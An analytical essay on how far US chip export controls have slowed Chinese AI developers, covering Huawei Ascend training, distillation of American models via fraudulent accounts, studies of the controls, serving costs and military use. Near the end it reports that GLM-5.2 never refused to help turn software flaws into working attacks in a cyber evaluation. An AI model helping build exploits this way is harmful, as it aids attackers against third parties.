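If Chinese companies could train leading models on Huawei's Ascend chips, controls on Nvidia's chips would matter less. Huawei trained a language model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and reported results similar to those of DeepSeek's R1. Z.ai trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware and released it in January 2026.

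The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers helping on site, but had never completed a successful run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for answering users. This split makes sense because a training run needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks, while a fault in a chip that answers users affects only a few requests.

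Chinese developers can train large models on Ascend chips, but at least in 2025 it took more time and engineering. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips, which suggests that it expects training on them to get easier, or that it has few other ways to get so many chips.

### Learning from American models

Distillation takes little compute. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total is 32 billion tokens, or 0.2 percent of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Data on that scale can replace some of the compute-intensive trial and error in later stages of training, because the model being trained starts from reasoning that already works, but it is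 too little to replace the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text.

Moonshot says that Kimi K3's performance comes from new designs, not copying, and 佘 lists several, including a new training algorithm and a more efficient way to process long texts. 佘 also calls K3.1 Pro a counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend on distillation, because Moonshot improved it after American companies strengthened their defenses. This is a fair point, but Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further and could have collected the data before the defenses improved.

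The cyber results are also ambiguous. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed well below the best American models at hacking tasks, despite its strong general scores. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible reason. American companies restrict their models' help with hacking, so a model trained on their outputs would have few good answers to learn from. Three months later, K3.1 Pro matched a leading American model from June on UK AISI's simulated networks. Either Moonshot learned to train these skills itself or the two sets of tests measure different things.

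Distillation lets Chinese developers benefit from compute that American companies paid for, so a small gap in test scores between Chinese and American models doesn't prove that compute is unimportant. Better defenses against distillation would also make the chip controls more effective. When the defenses and the controls tighten at the same time, as in late 2026, a slowdown in Chinese progress can't be attributed to either one alone.

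### How much of the gap do chips explain?

Any estimate of the export controls' effect depends on a guess about how Chinese companies would have done without them. The controls explain none of the seven-month gap if those companies would have trailed by that much anyway, and all of it if they would have drawn level. The effect could be larger than the gap if Chinese companies with unlimited chips would have taken the lead.

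Chips alone are a poor guide to how far behind a developer will be, as a rough calculation shows. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. By that rule, a developer with a sixteenth of the compute would be four halvings, or 32 months, behind, but Kimi K2 Thinking was only about seven months behind. Either the rule is too simple or Chinese developers made up most of the difference in other ways, such as distillation, published research and better engineering.

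The controls have become broader since 2022, but the gap between US and Chinese models has not steadily widened. This also counts against the view that the gap follows directly from access to chips. Supporters of the controls can answer that the gap would have closed without them.

Several other things differ between the two countries:

- **Money.** Z.ai's entire revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, which would buy about 3,000 GB300s at $35,000 each. For a company of that size, money was probably as tight a limit as export rules. Its market value had grown to $65 billion by July 2026, so it can now raise far more, and chips are more likely to be what holds it back.
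- **Talent.** China trains a great many researchers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites research that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate studies there. Many of them work for American companies, however, where they help to widen the gap.
- **Data and customers.** American companies have more paying users of coding tools and other demanding products, and they can learn from how people use them.
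- **Time.** Developers need months to install chips and more months to train and test a model. The effects of the November 2026 rule should mostly appear in models released in 2027.

These causes also affect each other. A company with too few chips serves fewer customers, earns less and finds it harder to keep its best researchers. An analyst who controls for revenue would therefore leave part of the chips' effect out of the estimate.

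### Studies of the controls

No published study convincingly estimates how many months the controls have cost Chinese AI. The existing ones measure something nearby.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, compared how often developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, copied ("forked") projects related to language models in the weeks around major American policy events and in other weeks. Around the events, forks rose by 0.143 per project per week for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference, 0.131, is about one extra fork a week for every eight projects. It was largest around export controls that directly limited access to compute. They also found that Chinese research shifted after 2022 toward methods that save compute, such as compressing models.

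The study rightly describes these results as associations, because policy events can coincide with other news. DeepSeek released R1 a week after the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, and either event could have drawn Chinese developers to GitHub. American developers are an imperfect comparison group, since they may react to different news. Above all, copying a project shows interest in it but doesn't measure how good anyone's models are. The study supports the idea that the controls pushed Chinese developers toward open and efficient models, but it doesn't show whether those developers ended up further ahead or further behind.

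*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign that export controls hindered innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. But the sample is small, a patent may not lead to a working chip, and a company may spend more on research because it has lost a supplier and must now develop what it used to buy. The study also covers chipmakers, not developers of AI models.

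Modeling studies have the opposite weakness, because they cover the inputs to AI models but not the models themselves. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) examines the gaps in chip performance that the controls might create, and Rhodium Group projects how much compute each country would have under different policies. Estimating the effect on models also requires a rule for converting compute into capability, and the simple rule above was wrong by two years.

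A better study might compare Chinese developers that had large stocks of Nvidia chips when a rule took effect with those that did not. Differences between their later models could show how much the chips helped. But there are only about a dozen serious developers, and the ones that stocked up early may also have been better run.

### Training, serving, experiments and military use

The controls seem to have had a limited effect on whether a Chinese company can train one good model. Moonshot built a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in 2026, and several companies have come within months of the American leaders. The evidence is fairly strong, because outsiders can download the models and test them. However, it comes from a period when the controls had large gaps, and many companies trained on rented or smuggled chips. Stricter controls could have a bigger effect, as Moonshot expects.

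Serving many users requires chips for as long as they keep using the model, so a shortage should have more effect here. The usage limits are consistent with that, but the evidence from prices is less clear. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated in July that Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task on its index, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2.11 per task on a later version of the index, partly because it writes very long answers. Scarce chips may have contributed to the increase, but a company can also charge more for a better product.

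Chinese companies can avoid part of the problem by releasing their models' weights. A cloud company in Texas or Frankfurt can run GLM-5.2 on Nvidia chips that Z.ai could not buy, as CAISI did for its tests. Z.ai gains users and influence, but the cloud company keeps most of the revenue. There is moderate evidence that export controls limit Chinese companies' own services, but little that they limit the worldwide use of Chinese models.

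The chip shortage may do the most damage by limiting the number of experiments. Researchers try many ideas on small models before they choose a design for a large one, and a company that can run a tenth as many trials will find fewer improvements. Lin's comparison with OpenAI describes this effect. It is also the hardest effect to verify, since companies rarely publish their failed experiments or say how they divide their chips. The evidence is plausible but thin, and it comes mostly from the developers. The effect would grow if AI systems took over more of the research, because each automated researcher needs compute. Rhodium Group considers that possibility central to the debate over the controls.

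There is almost no direct public evidence about military use, which is the official reason for the controls. Cyber tests are the closest substitute. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21 on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 57 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 never refused to help with the attacks.

The Chinese armed forces can benefit from a leading model without training one, because they can download any open-weight model. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the military had adapted one of Meta's models, with only 13 billion parameters, for intelligence work. A few dozen chips are enough for that, and no export rule is likely to keep so few out of China. Export controls can still matter if they delay the best models the military could adapt, or leave it with too few chips to run them widely in a crisis. The delay can't be much longer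 for the military than for civilian developers. Whether the military would run short of chips depends on how many it could take over from civilian companies, which outsiders don't know.
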